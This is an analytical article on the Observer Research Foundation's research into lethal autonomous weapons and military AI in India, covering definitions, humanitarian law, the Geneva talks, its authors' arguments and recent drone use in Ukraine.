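# Observer Research Foundation work on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

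## ORF and the debate over autonomous weapons

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank headquartered in New Delhi, has published work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since at least 2016. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once activated. ORF's work covers whether India should build them, how far its armed forces already use artificial intelligence, and what India should seek from the international talks on rules. Those talks began in Geneva in 2014 and now run alongside the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, but states have not yet agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

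### The institution and its authors

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) says it began in 1990, as India was rethinking its place in the world economy, and first brought economists and policymakers together to present an agenda for reform. It gradually turned to foreign affairs. It describes its analysis as non-partisan and independent, and its mandate as helping to build "a strong and prosperous India". It works from Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai and has affiliates in the Middle East and in Washington, where ORF America opened in 2020. Among the research centres on ORF's website, the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology and the Strategic Studies Programme are the most relevant to military AI. Others cover energy, cities, economic growth and India's neighbours. ORF publishes short commentaries, a series of brief articles called Expert Speak, and longer issue briefs, occasional papers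 and special reports.

ORF declares its income in two running lists, *Domestic contributions received* and *Foreign contributions received*. The entries for the year to March 2025 add up to about Rs 554 million, or roughly $6.5 million. Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate, gave about two-fifths of that, Rs 225 million, as core funding and general grants. The Indian arm of the oil company Aramco came second with Rs 85 million. The following year, foreign donors gave about Rs 295 million. Nearly two-thirds came from the Gates Foundation, and the British Foreign Office and the US State Department also contributed.

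Some ORF donors have a direct interest in autonomous weapons. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin has appeared on ORF's list of domestic donors since late 2017 and gave Rs 8.9 million in the year to March 2025. General Atomics, which makes the Predator drones that India has sought to buy, made three payments between 2020 and 2023, totalling Rs 15.8 million. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, gave smaller sums in 2017, 2020 and 2021. ORF's lists do not include the projects these donors funded, so they do not show whether any of the money supported work on weapons. An older entry is for the Chinese consulate in Kolkata, which gave Rs 17.6 million in 2016 and 2017, according to *ORF too got China fund* in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer.

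The Indian government provides a small and uneven share of ORF's income. The Ministry of External Affairs gave Rs 52 million in the year to March 2024 and Rs 15.5 million the following year. ORF has a closer tie to the ministry through the Raisina Dialogue, the annual foreign policy conference they organise together in New Delhi. These ties do not make ORF's papers statements of government policy. In the spring of 2016, during a quarter when the ministry gave it Rs 6.6 million, ORF published a brief arguing that India's approach to the Geneva talks might not be sustainable.

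That brief was the Observer Research Foundation's *Command and Ctrl* (2016), by Bedavyasa Mohanty. Like ORF's other online articles, it carries a notice that the views are the author's. The printed edition describes Mohanty as a lawyer in ORF's Cyber Initiative who worked mainly on cyber security and encryption. Trisha Ray was a Junior Fellow in the same initiative when she wrote the second of ORF's main papers on autonomous weapons. *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018) examines their uses for middle powers, states such as India and South Korea that have regional military weight but are not great powers. Ray has since moved to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

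Kartik Bommakanti writes about the armed forces themselves. *AI in the Indian Armed Services* (2021), his survey of their doctrine and equipment, appeared in a journal affiliated with the Indian army while he was a Fellow at ORF. He later became a Senior Fellow in the Strategic Studies Programme. He also wrote an ORF special report, *Emerging Technologies and India's Defence Preparedness* (2023), with four co-authors. More recent pieces on ORF's page about AI in warfare are by other writers, including Lieutenant General Karanbir Singh Brar.

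### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop 2023). Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override but that do not need the operator's input to fire. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human" but found the definition otherwise unchanged.

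The Red Cross definition, which Mohanty quotes from a statement of April 2016, covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions". Those functions are selecting a target (including searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (including neutralising, damaging or destroying it). Mohanty calls this the more expansive definition, and its wording is broader, since it spells out each step and does not mention activation or operators. But both definitions depend on the same two acts, and it is hard to think of a weapon in service that would meet only one of them. The two bodies differ far more over policy. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need special internal review, whereas the Red Cross wants new international law.

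Even an agreed wording can cause trouble, as old defensive weapons show. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, since 1978. Once the crew switches it to automatic, the Phalanx searches for incoming missiles, evaluates and tracks them, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed them. The crew may have only seconds to respond to an anti-ship missile, too little time to approve each burst. The gun therefore selects and attacks targets by itself, as both definitions require, and it did so for decades before diplomats took up the subject. Germany's Mantis gun defends army bases in a similar way. Israel's Iron Dome, which Bommakanti classes as autonomous, does the same against rockets.

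Few governments want to ban guns that shoot down missiles. Mohanty suggests that defensive weapons aimed at objects may not merit international attention, and that policymakers should consider whether a weapon is meant to kill. The US Department of Defense made a similar exception in its 2012 directive, which allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that were very fast or overwhelming in number, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. That exception has since widened. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive also exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment.

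Other states define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the Phalanx, and almost every other weapon, falls outside the definition. Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024) collected several of these definitions in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* for Carnegie India, a research centre in New Delhi. China's 2018 definition required complete autonomy and no means of stopping the weapon after deployment, so a weapon with an off switch would not qualify. France described weapons that can modify their own programming and set their own objectives. Russia in 2022 treated LAWS as future weapons that no army yet has. Ray reported in Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* that British officials have also held that no existing weapon qualifies. A state can support a ban on weapons defined in this way without giving up anything in its arsenal. The term was still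 disputed in July 2026, when Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on its meaning.

Many writers avoid the question of definition and classify weapons by the role a person plays in firing them. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop can fire by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Ray illustrates the first arrangement with the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea. In its supervised mode, the gun detects an intruder, alerts an operator and waits for permission to shoot. It also had a mode that needed no permission, but after criticism South Korea made the operator's decision a permanent requirement. Whether the gun needed approval had thus depended on a setting, which an inspector might not be able to determine from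 the hardware. The Phalanx has a human on the loop when it operates automatically with a crew ready to shut it off. The value of that supervision depends on how long the crew has to notice a mistake.

ORF authors use the word "automated" differently. Mohanty applies it to weapons over which people keep substantial control, such as remotely piloted aircraft, and places them at the opposite end of the scale from autonomous weapons. Bommakanti applies it to Iron Dome, which he counts as an autonomous weapon. He contrasts Iron Dome with the semi-autonomous Predator drone, which can fly to its destination unaided but releases its weapons only when its operator decides.

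### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. India has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the three rules below as customary law, which binds every state.

Suppose that an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy a rocket launcher parked beside a school.

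- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The drone may strike the launcher, but not the school or a delivery lorry of similar shape.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying one idle launcher would not justify killing a class of children.
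- **Precaution** requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as waiting until the school has closed. They must also call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

The rules require different things of a machine. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which better sensors and software can improve, though a surrendering fighter or a farmer with a rifle is harder to recognise than a launcher. Proportionality requires weighing lives against a military gain that changes during the battle. Destroying the same launcher matters more if it is about to fire on a town. Precaution assumes that someone or something can still stop the attack, and this is where Mohanty finds the clearest legal difficulty. Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend a strike once its target proves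 not to be military, but there may be no way to intervene after an autonomous weapon has released its payload.

Mohanty therefore expects compliance to vary with the battlefield. He sees little obstacle to using these weapons at sea and in the air, where civilians are few, but thinks they may break existing law in cities. He mistakenly reads Article 58 as obliging the attacker to clear civilians from the area, but it applies to whichever side controls those civilians, usually the defender. In the example above, the army that parked the launcher there would be responsible for keeping it and the schoolchildren apart.

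### The Geneva talks to 2019

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN arms treaty. The convention is a framework to which its members have so far added five protocols, each restricting a particular kind of weapon or its effects. One requires the parties to a war to clear unexploded munitions from territory they control. Supporters of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons have often meant a sixth protocol.

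The members take decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. There were 127 members when researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the procedure. The states developing the weapons have the most reason to object, and they lose more by staying silent than by blocking a proposal. In 2018, by Ray's count, 26 countries wanted a ban, while four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council rejected one outright. The fifth, China, favoured banning the use of LAWS but not their development. Some governments would rather work in the UN General Assembly because it can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority.

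There is still a serious case for consensus. The SIPRI researchers point out that an agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers, and that the Geneva talks are among the few places where those powers still discuss arms control. Bhatt and Bharadwaj add that General Assembly resolutions are often not binding. A majority can produce a text more quickly, but the states that build autonomous weapons can still refuse to sign it.

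The CCW's members held informal expert meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016. At their review conference in December 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. All members of the convention may take part, and observer states, international organisations and civil society groups may attend. The group's basic tasks were to identify the characteristics of LAWS, develop a working definition, and examine how IHL applies to them.

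India chaired the group in its first two years, 2017 and 2018, through the diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill. A 2017 article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said the Indian chair would have to find agreement on when a weapon counts as autonomous, and on whether any rules should cover only future weapons or also those already in service with some autonomy, such as the Phalanx gun. The article warned that both questions were politically loaded because the answers would affect weapons programmes in the United States, Russia and China.

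The group made more progress on general principles. Ray summarises its 2018 report in three: people remain accountable and cannot pass that accountability to machines, states must protect these weapons against theft and hacking, and IHL applies to all new weapons. At the August 2018 session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty on "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much control a person must keep over the use of force, but the group did not open negotiations.

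In 2019, after India's term as chair, the group adopted 11 guiding principles that built on the 2018 list. They cover the application of IHL, human responsibility, legal review of new weapons, risk reduction and the protection of civilian technology from undue restriction. According to Bhatt and Bharadwaj, India was instrumental in getting the group to agree on them. The principles do not bind states, prohibit any weapon or specify how much human control is enough. They also left open both questions the Indian chair faced in 2017.

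## Two ORF papers on whether India should build autonomous weapons

Bedavyasa Mohanty and Trisha Ray both concluded that India should develop autonomous weapons, but for different reasons. Mohanty's 2016 brief is mainly about the balance of power in South Asia and the rules that might govern these weapons. Ray's 2018 paper is about the jobs the weapons could do, such as guarding a border or a harbour.

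### Regulating use instead of development

Mohanty concludes that governments should leave development alone and regulate how armies use autonomous weapons. These weapons depend on machine learning, which companies and laboratories develop for both civilian and military purposes. He argues that restricting machine learning would hold back useful civilian products, and that because it advances in small steps, officials would struggle to tell which advances have a military use. New international rules also take years of consultation, while he expected computing power to keep doubling every two years for another two decades.

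Recent evidence from Ukraine supports his point about components. Investigators there have found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer designed for civilian robots, in Russian attack drones and in a new cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The computer costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but says it cannot track resales. The one in the missile dated from March 2025, after Western countries had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

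But a treaty can ban a weapon without banning its parts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which India has joined, forbids states to develop chlorine as a weapon but lets them treat water with it. A ban on developing autonomous weapons could likewise allow image recognition, though software would be much harder to inspect than a chemical plant. The argument from speed also counts against rules on use, because states need years to negotiate those too. Mohanty also concedes that once a country has developed these weapons, it will be difficult to restrict them to certain battlefields or branches of the military, which is a reason to regulate development.

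He would base the rules on lethality rather than autonomy, which would exempt defensive guns such as the Phalanx. As an example of a worrying trend, he cites an uncrewed American ship, then in sea trials, that could track submarines by itself for 60 to 90 days. Yet a ship that only follows submarines would pass a lethality test more easily than a cheap armed drone. The test is also hard to apply because a weapon aimed at objects can kill the people inside or beside them.

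### Pakistan, China and the balance of power

India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, and Mohanty wants it to keep that advantage. He expects Pakistan to seek autonomous weapons to close the gap, presumably because machines could make up for some of the troops and equipment it lacks. He thinks Pakistan would probably get them from China, which already had a head start. He offers no evidence of a planned transfer, but China supplies most of Pakistan's imported arms, so one is plausible.

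India was trying to preserve its position through diplomacy, and its ambassador, D.B. Venkatesh Verma, asked the Geneva meeting to ensure that the technology gap between states did not widen. Mohanty dated this statement to April 2016, but his endnote links to a file labelled 2015, so it probably comes from the previous year's meeting. He doubted that talks would slow anyone down, so he argued that India should develop the weapons itself, with companies such as Infosys and Tata working alongside the state's defence laboratories. He wanted India to import what it could not yet make, above all from the United States, and to help write the international norms, including a lasting definition of meaningful human control.

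These aims conflict. Mohanty wants an international regime that permits the transfer of key technologies, because export controls such as the Wassenaar Arrangement were hindering Indian research. India joined the arrangement in 2017, which somewhat weakens this complaint. A regime that made it easier for America to sell to India would also make it harder to object when China sold to Pakistan. Building autonomous weapons might keep India ahead, but it would not prevent Pakistan from acquiring its own, and both sides could then attack faster.

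### The law without Additional Protocol I

In the legal analysis, Mohanty goes through Additional Protocol I article by article but never mentions that India has not joined it. Most of the analysis still applies to India, because much of the protocol has an equivalent in customary law.

| Article | Rule | Does custom fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 35(2) | No weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering | Yes |
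| 35(3) | No widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment | Disputed, especially by nuclear powers |
| 36 | Legal review of new weapons | Doubtful |
| 48 and 51(4) | Attack only specific military objectives | Yes |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that proves to be civilian | Yes |

The doubtful entry, Article 36, matters most to a country deciding whether to build a weapon. It obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, and Mohanty presents this as a duty of every nation. The Red Cross has argued that it should be, since a state cannot respect limits on its weapons without checking those weapons. But the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law does not include such a review among its rules, so India may have no legal duty to review an autonomous weapon before giving it to soldiers.

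Mohanty finds nothing in Article 35 that would ban autonomous weapons as such, provided that their programmers set careful limits. He is more worried about Article 51, because a machine that responds to whatever it classifies as a threat may not be attacking a specific military objective. His objection under Article 57, that no one can intervene after the weapon has fired, is less convincing, because the same is true of an artillery shell. The greater difficulty is that the duty to cancel an attack arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian, which may not happen if nobody is watching.

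Joining the protocol would not settle every case, because it mainly covers wars between states and India's fighting in Kashmir has largely been against insurgents. Ray suggests that India stayed out because it had reservations about treating insurgencies and self-determination movements as international conflicts.

### Who decides to fire in Ukraine

Mohanty ends by arguing that the legal problem might remain small for some time. An attack involves finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, planning the strike, firing, and assessing the damage. He cites Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who argued in an article that firing takes the least time, so an army would gain little by removing the person from that step. Machines would be more useful for searching for targets and assessing damage. Mohanty does not fully commit to this view, but he notes that if it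 is right, the law becomes much simpler.

A decade later, that description still fit most strikes. In June 2026, pilots flew most of the drones in Ukraine, and the country kept a human in the loop for combat decisions, according to a Reuters interview in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen.

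Russia appears to have gone further on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated an attack that day on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and the Russian news site Meduza summarised its findings in *NYT* (2026). About six drones flew in a group. They had cameras but no antennas, and sent no radio signals. Ukrainian experts examined the computer from one of them and found images of the terrain, as well as code showing what the drone had been trained to attack. They believe that operators set the station as the destination and that the drone chose its own target on arrival, probably propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, killing three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone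 using an autonomous system.

The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the newspaper's photographs show drones other than the one that killed. A person had also chosen the station, so the machine made only the last decision, but Dahm had expected people to keep that decision. Meduza also reports that Ukraine is running its own tests of such weapons in Crimea.

Dahm's reasoning was about time, but a pilot also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A drone without an antenna cannot be jammed this way, so an army may want to remove the pilot even if doing so saves no time. The time saved is also becoming more important, because as the other steps in a strike get faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. Russia has been giving front-line units a system called Svod, which it tested in late 2025. Such systems combine reports from drones and other sensors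 and can cut the time needed to find and strike a target to minutes, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that people could eventually slow decisions down.

Keeping a person in the chain may not keep the law simple either. Both armies say that their software offers options and a commander chooses. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that it was impossible to find out how far this was true, and that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within the next few years. If so, people will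 soon stop making the decision to fire.

### Borders, cities and the sea

Ray thinks the debate has paid too much attention to the great powers. She identifies three places where middle powers could use autonomous systems, starting with contested borders. South Korea expects its population to fall by a quarter by 2060, and its border with the North contains an estimated 1.1 million mines, so it has good reason to replace patrols with machines. India has no shortage of recruits, with more than 250,000 people in its Border Security Force, but they work in harsh conditions, and Ray cites government figures showing more deaths by suicide (529) than in action (491). She would begin with sensors that monitor the border and alert soldiers. India was already testing a network of radar, thermal cameras and balloons, though delays and a lack of skilled staff were hampering it.

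Her example of an armed system is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that needs an operator's permission to fire. One operator can control several guns, so a small force can cover more ground. Ray also writes that the gun can issue spoken warnings and recognise surrender when a person raises their arms or drops a weapon. Her source is a 79-second demonstration video, which is weak evidence for how the gun would behave in fog, in the dark or with a frightened deserter.

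Ray hopes that autonomous systems will save lives in cities. Civilian deaths in Kashmir rose from 15 in 2016 to 40 in 2017, when 75 police officers and soldiers also died. She imagines a swarm of drones mapping a district and marking its schools and hospitals for protection. A commander then adjusts the plan and sends in troops, with armed drones to shield them from enemy drones and uncrewed vehicles to bring supplies and evacuate the wounded. The Kashmir figures do not separately count civilians whom soldiers killed after mistaking them for militants, the kind of death that better recognition could prevent. As evidence of progress in recognition, Ray cites software that was notable for how fast researchers trained it. Training took four minutes, and the software then classified a standard set of photographs with 75% accuracy. She accepts that machine learning was not reliable enough for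 full autonomy in a city.

The third use is at sea. In 2016 the Indian navy inaugurated an Israeli-made system that uses radar, cameras and sonar to detect threats near harbours. It operates in Visakhapatnam and in Mumbai, which terrorists attacked from the sea in 2008. The system can raise an alarm but cannot act on it. Ray would add armed drones and underwater vehicles that could inspect an intruder, warn it, fire warning shots and, with a person's approval, sink it. She also wants autonomous minesweepers. The need for them is hard to measure because she writes in one passage that the navy has two working minesweepers and in another that it has none.

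Mohanty likewise considered the sea an easy case because few civilians are there, but Ray's examples suggest otherwise. Harbours are full of civilian boats, and she mentions Chinese fishing vessels in Indonesian waters as possible targets for deterrence. In peacetime these are matters for the police or coastguard, and the laws of war would not permit sinking a fishing boat for trespassing.

Many of the benefits Ray describes also come from machines that do not select and attack targets. India could benefit from sensors, mapping drones, supply vehicles and minesweepers without deciding to build lethal autonomous weapons.

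### Approval and supervision

Ray claims that human accountability will usually help a military mission. In Kashmir, where most civilians are Indian citizens, soldiers need local cooperation and lose it when they kill the wrong people. At sea, a person can weigh the diplomatic consequences of sinking a ship, which she thinks a machine cannot do. She limits the claim to democracies with some transparency, because a government that cannot be held to account has less reason to avoid civilian deaths.

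In cities, Ray wants someone to be accountable for each death, but fears that an operator would face too many decisions to make them all in time. She therefore prefers a human on the loop, with skilled operators supervising the weapons.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose one operator controls six guns and needs 20 seconds to check each alert. On a quiet border, each gun sends one alert an hour, and checking them takes the operator two minutes of every hour. In a street battle, each gun sends one alert a minute, so 30 arrive in the first five minutes, but the operator can check only 15. The next alert has to wait another five minutes, by which time an ambush may be over. There is no queue if the guns can fire unless the operator stops them.

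Suppose civilians triggered three of those 30 alerts. Guns that need approval will fire on them only if the operator makes a mistake, but supervised guns will fire unless the operator steps in. If the guns fire after ten seconds, the operator cannot finish even one 20-second check. Supervision protects the soldiers by shifting the risk of delay to anyone the machine has misidentified. It also leaves the operator accountable for shots that no one had time to examine.

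The trade-off is much better when the targets are objects. Armed drones that shoot down other drones, as in Ray's scenario, could fire under supervision with far less risk to civilians than guns aimed at people. Human approval also does not always protect civilians. Israel's Lavender software identifies targets quickly in Gaza, but Rajpurohit (2026) writes in *Force Multipliers* that it has raised concerns about proportionality and accountability in dense urban areas.

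### Ray's recommendations

Ray makes three recommendations to India. The first is to train more people who understand both AI and the armed forces, through university programmes with a military pathway. She cites an index in which India ranked 92nd of 118 countries for attracting talent.

She then proposes a Futures Command in each of the three services, modelled on the one the US Army created in 2018. These commands would plan purchases years ahead, set problems for private companies to solve and let soldiers test the prototypes. Sujeet Samaddar, a retired commodore, told her that the services specify what should go into a weapon instead of what it should achieve, and buy in small batches that give manufacturers little reason to invest. The navy had tried three times in a decade to buy minesweepers.

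Each command would have a committee on human accountability. It would decide when a weapon may use lethal force outside a conflict, such as on naval patrol, and require a failure modes and effects analysis of every AI system the forces acquire. In this method, engineers list the ways a product could fail, work out the consequences of each and try to reduce the most serious. For the Zaporizhzhia drone, they might have listed "cannot fly around a building" as a failure and an explosion among bystanders as its consequence. The method works less well for failures that no one thinks to list, which are common in machine learning.

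The proposal for committees is the most useful, since they could carry out the legal reviews that India may have no duty to conduct. But Ray places them inside the commands that would buy the weapons, and a committee that reported to someone else would find it easier to reject a weapon.

### Destroying nuclear weapons before use

Ray's boldest suggestion is that an autonomous network of sensors and conventional weapons could destroy Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, before Pakistan used them. Pakistan relies on these weapons and on rapid mobilisation to counter Cold Start, an Indian plan for quick, limited attacks across the border. In the same discussion, Ray describes autonomous systems as a plausible tool for "preventing and de-escalating border conflicts".

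The two claims are hard to reconcile. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither may want to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other will shoot first. If Pakistani commanders believed India could destroy their weapons within minutes, they would have reason to scatter them, let officers in the field decide when to fire, or use them early. Indian commanders, expecting this, would have reason to attack sooner.

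Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang studied this danger in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019). They concluded that a disarming strike on Pakistan would be exceptionally difficult, and that fear of one could by itself cause an arms race and make crises more dangerous. They wrote mainly about missiles, surveillance and missile defence, but Ray's network would create the same fear. The network would also have to be almost perfect to disarm Pakistan. If Pakistan had a hypothetical 24 launchers and India had a 95% chance of destroying each, India would have only about a 29% chance of destroying them all.

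Ray's own rule for the sea is also an argument against the idea. If a machine cannot weigh the diplomatic consequences of sinking a boat, it should not decide whether to attack a nuclear arsenal. Her claim about calming conflicts is more plausible for sensors, which reduce the fear of surprise attack, and for fixed guns like the SGR-A1, which cannot strike deep inside another country.

### Where the authors agree and differ

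Mohanty and Ray both regard the spread of military AI as inevitable and think India should prepare by building up its own industry. Both want limits on the machines' autonomy. Mohanty looks to new international norms to set them, while Ray expects those norms to take years and wants India's armed forces to start with their own rules. Mohanty would have India import American technology to catch up. Ray also expects India to buy at first, but wants it to become a producer so that its weapons suit its terrain and conflicts.

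Mohanty and Ray differ most over the use of autonomous weapons in cities. Mohanty thinks it may break the law, whereas Ray hopes that, with proper supervision, the weapons will reduce civilian deaths. Her hope is also in tension with India's diplomatic position. In the statement Mohanty cites, Ambassador Verma warned against encouraging the use of these weapons on the presumption that they would cause fewer casualties.

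## ORF research on AI in India's armed forces

Mohanty and Ray wrote mainly about weapons India might acquire, but other ORF researchers have studied the AI that India's armed forces already use. Several of them think the forces have bought equipment faster than they have worked out how to fight with it. India began building institutions for military AI in 2018, and by March 2026 its three services had formally embraced autonomous weapons in a joint policy.

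### Councils, projects and money

The defence ministry set up an AI task force in February 2018 under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata conglomerate, and the task force reported that June. Two permanent bodies followed in February 2019, according to Manoj Joshi's ORF commentary *AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, sets overall direction. The Defence AI Project Agency runs projects with the services, state laboratories and industry.

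Published budget figures for the council and the agency differ by a factor of ten. Antara Vats, in the 2023 ORF special report by Bommakanti and colleagues, puts the council's budget at Rs 10 billion a year. Rahul Rawat (2024), in *The Case for Tech-Based Wargaming in the Indian Armed Forces*, puts the agency's at Rs 1 billion. The lower figure is more likely, because CENJOWS (2026), a think tank that serves all three armed services, also reports Rs 1 billion. That is about $12 million a year, or about $160,000 for each of 75 projects.

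The reported total has barely changed since 2022. In July of that year, the defence minister launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi, and Vats reports that about 100 more uses were in early stages. Mondaq's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026) counted "over 75" active projects. These sources count different things (products, uses and projects), so the totals do not prove that work has stalled. But if most of the 100 early uses had matured, the later count should be much higher.

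The forces are also working with Indian makers of language models. In February 2026, the army set up a laboratory with CoRover, the company behind BharatGPT. In October, the AI company Sarvam signed a memorandum with the headquarters that coordinates the three services, as reported in IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026).

### Doctrine and equipment

ORF is one of several Indian institutes working on these questions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Indian Armed Forces* (Reichberg and Roy 2024), a review for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists it with the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, which the defence ministry funds, and the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, which is close to the army. The same people often write for more than one institute. Lieutenant General Karanbir Singh Brar contributed an essay to ORF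 in November 2025, and Bommakanti published his 2021 survey in the land warfare centre's journal.

Bommakanti compared what each service's doctrine said about AI with the equipment it was using.

| Doctrine | What it says about AI | Equipment in use by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Army, 2018 | Part of a coming revolution in technology | Israeli surveillance drones, bomb-disposal robots |
| Air Force, 2012 | Does not use the term, but discusses the strengths and limits of remotely piloted aircraft | About five squadrons of drones, mainly for surveillance |
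| Navy, 2016 | Mentions neither AI nor uncrewed vehicles | Several squadrons of surveillance drones |
| Joint doctrine | Does not mention AI | Not applicable |

He thinks the air force had the most realistic view of AI and the army the most exaggerated. Army officers wrote of AI as something still to come, although the army had flown uncrewed aircraft for decades. His earliest example is an American target drone from the early 1970s, which flew on autopilot under radio control for gunnery practice.

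This example makes the gap look wider than it was, because few engineers would consider a radio-controlled target to be AI. If AI means software that learns from data, the army was largely right in 2018 to describe it as a future technology. Bommakanti himself quotes a retired general, R.S. Panwar, who wrote that year that India had hardly exploited AI in defence.

The criticism of India's doctrine is stronger if the example of target drones is left out. Rawat found that AI was still largely missing from doctrine in 2024. He explains that without doctrine on AI, officers cannot tell engineers what they need, and development loses direction. Bommakanti points out that India has acquired a capability before writing the doctrine for it in the past. It had what he calls a "nonweaponised" nuclear capability by 1989–1990 but no official nuclear doctrine until 2003. Political leaders kept control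 of the nuclear arsenal in the meantime, whereas drones go to infantry units, whose officers have more need of written guidance.

Bommakanti concluded that the drones then in operation were all remotely piloted and that the services used them overwhelmingly for surveillance. But he also mentioned air force orders for the Israeli Harpy, and the 2023 special report listed it among India's weapons. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source without an operator's approval. It therefore meets the American and Red Cross definitions of an autonomous weapon, although it targets radars rather than people.

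### The 2023 special report

In the special report's chapter on autonomous weapons, Yogesh Joshi argues that they will not win wars by themselves and work best alongside infantry, tanks and artillery. Azerbaijan's drones succeeded against Armenian forces with decrepit air defences and poor camouflage, and Ukraine's did well early in the war because Russian columns advanced without adequate protection. China and Pakistan would be harder targets. Joshi concludes that India should treat these weapons as additions to its existing forces.

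Most of the drones in Yogesh Joshi's examples had pilots on the ground, so they are better evidence about cheap aircraft than about autonomy. He also thought Ukraine's drones were more useful for harassment than for deciding battles, which now looks too dismissive. According to Manoj Joshi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions in December 2024 using only ground and aerial robots. But the robots fought as a combined force, much as Yogesh Joshi said successful armies would.

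He argues that a government that loses an uncrewed aircraft faces less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a pilot, but that leaders who risk fewer lives may start fights more readily. India might send drones across a disputed border more often because Pakistan could shoot them down without causing a crisis, so clashes could become more frequent even if each was less dangerous.

Yogesh Joshi recommends using drone swarms and loitering munitions, which wait over an area before diving at a target, on India's borders. They could attack Chinese air defences and supply bases. The army acquired its first offensive swarm in February 2023, and it can reportedly strike at least 50 km into enemy territory. Joshi also wanted the services to train drone operators together. The drone warfare school described in *India bets big on drones in push for military dominance* (Krishnan, 2025) does not meet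 that need because it belongs to the Border Security Force, a police force under the home ministry.

India's older surveillance drones had limited range because they lacked satellite links. In another chapter, Bommakanti and Shimona Mohan propose a network of satellites in several orbits to address this. Satellites 500 to 1,500 km up respond quickly and are easy to replace, but a large network gives hackers many ways in. Those at 36,000 km are harder to hit, since a Chinese missile would take about five hours to arrive, but there are few of them, so losing one would be serious. A secure network also makes it easier to keep a person in the loop, because a drone that loses its link must return, wait or act alone.

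Vats covers AI more broadly, including software that analyses drone footage, robots on rails that recognise faces along the border, and a program that predicts aircraft faults. She says India has also deployed autonomous offensive systems on land, at sea and in the air, but does not name any. At the 2022 exhibition the army's deputy chief, Lieutenant General Shantanu Dayal, called its work with AI so far "very rudimentary".

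Vats wants more investment, closer cooperation between the services, and research to reduce false alarms. Reducing false alarms matters even for a system used only for surveillance. If border cameras recorded 10,000 harmless movements a night and wrongly flagged 1% of them, soldiers would have to check 100 false alarms and might soon stop taking alerts seriously.

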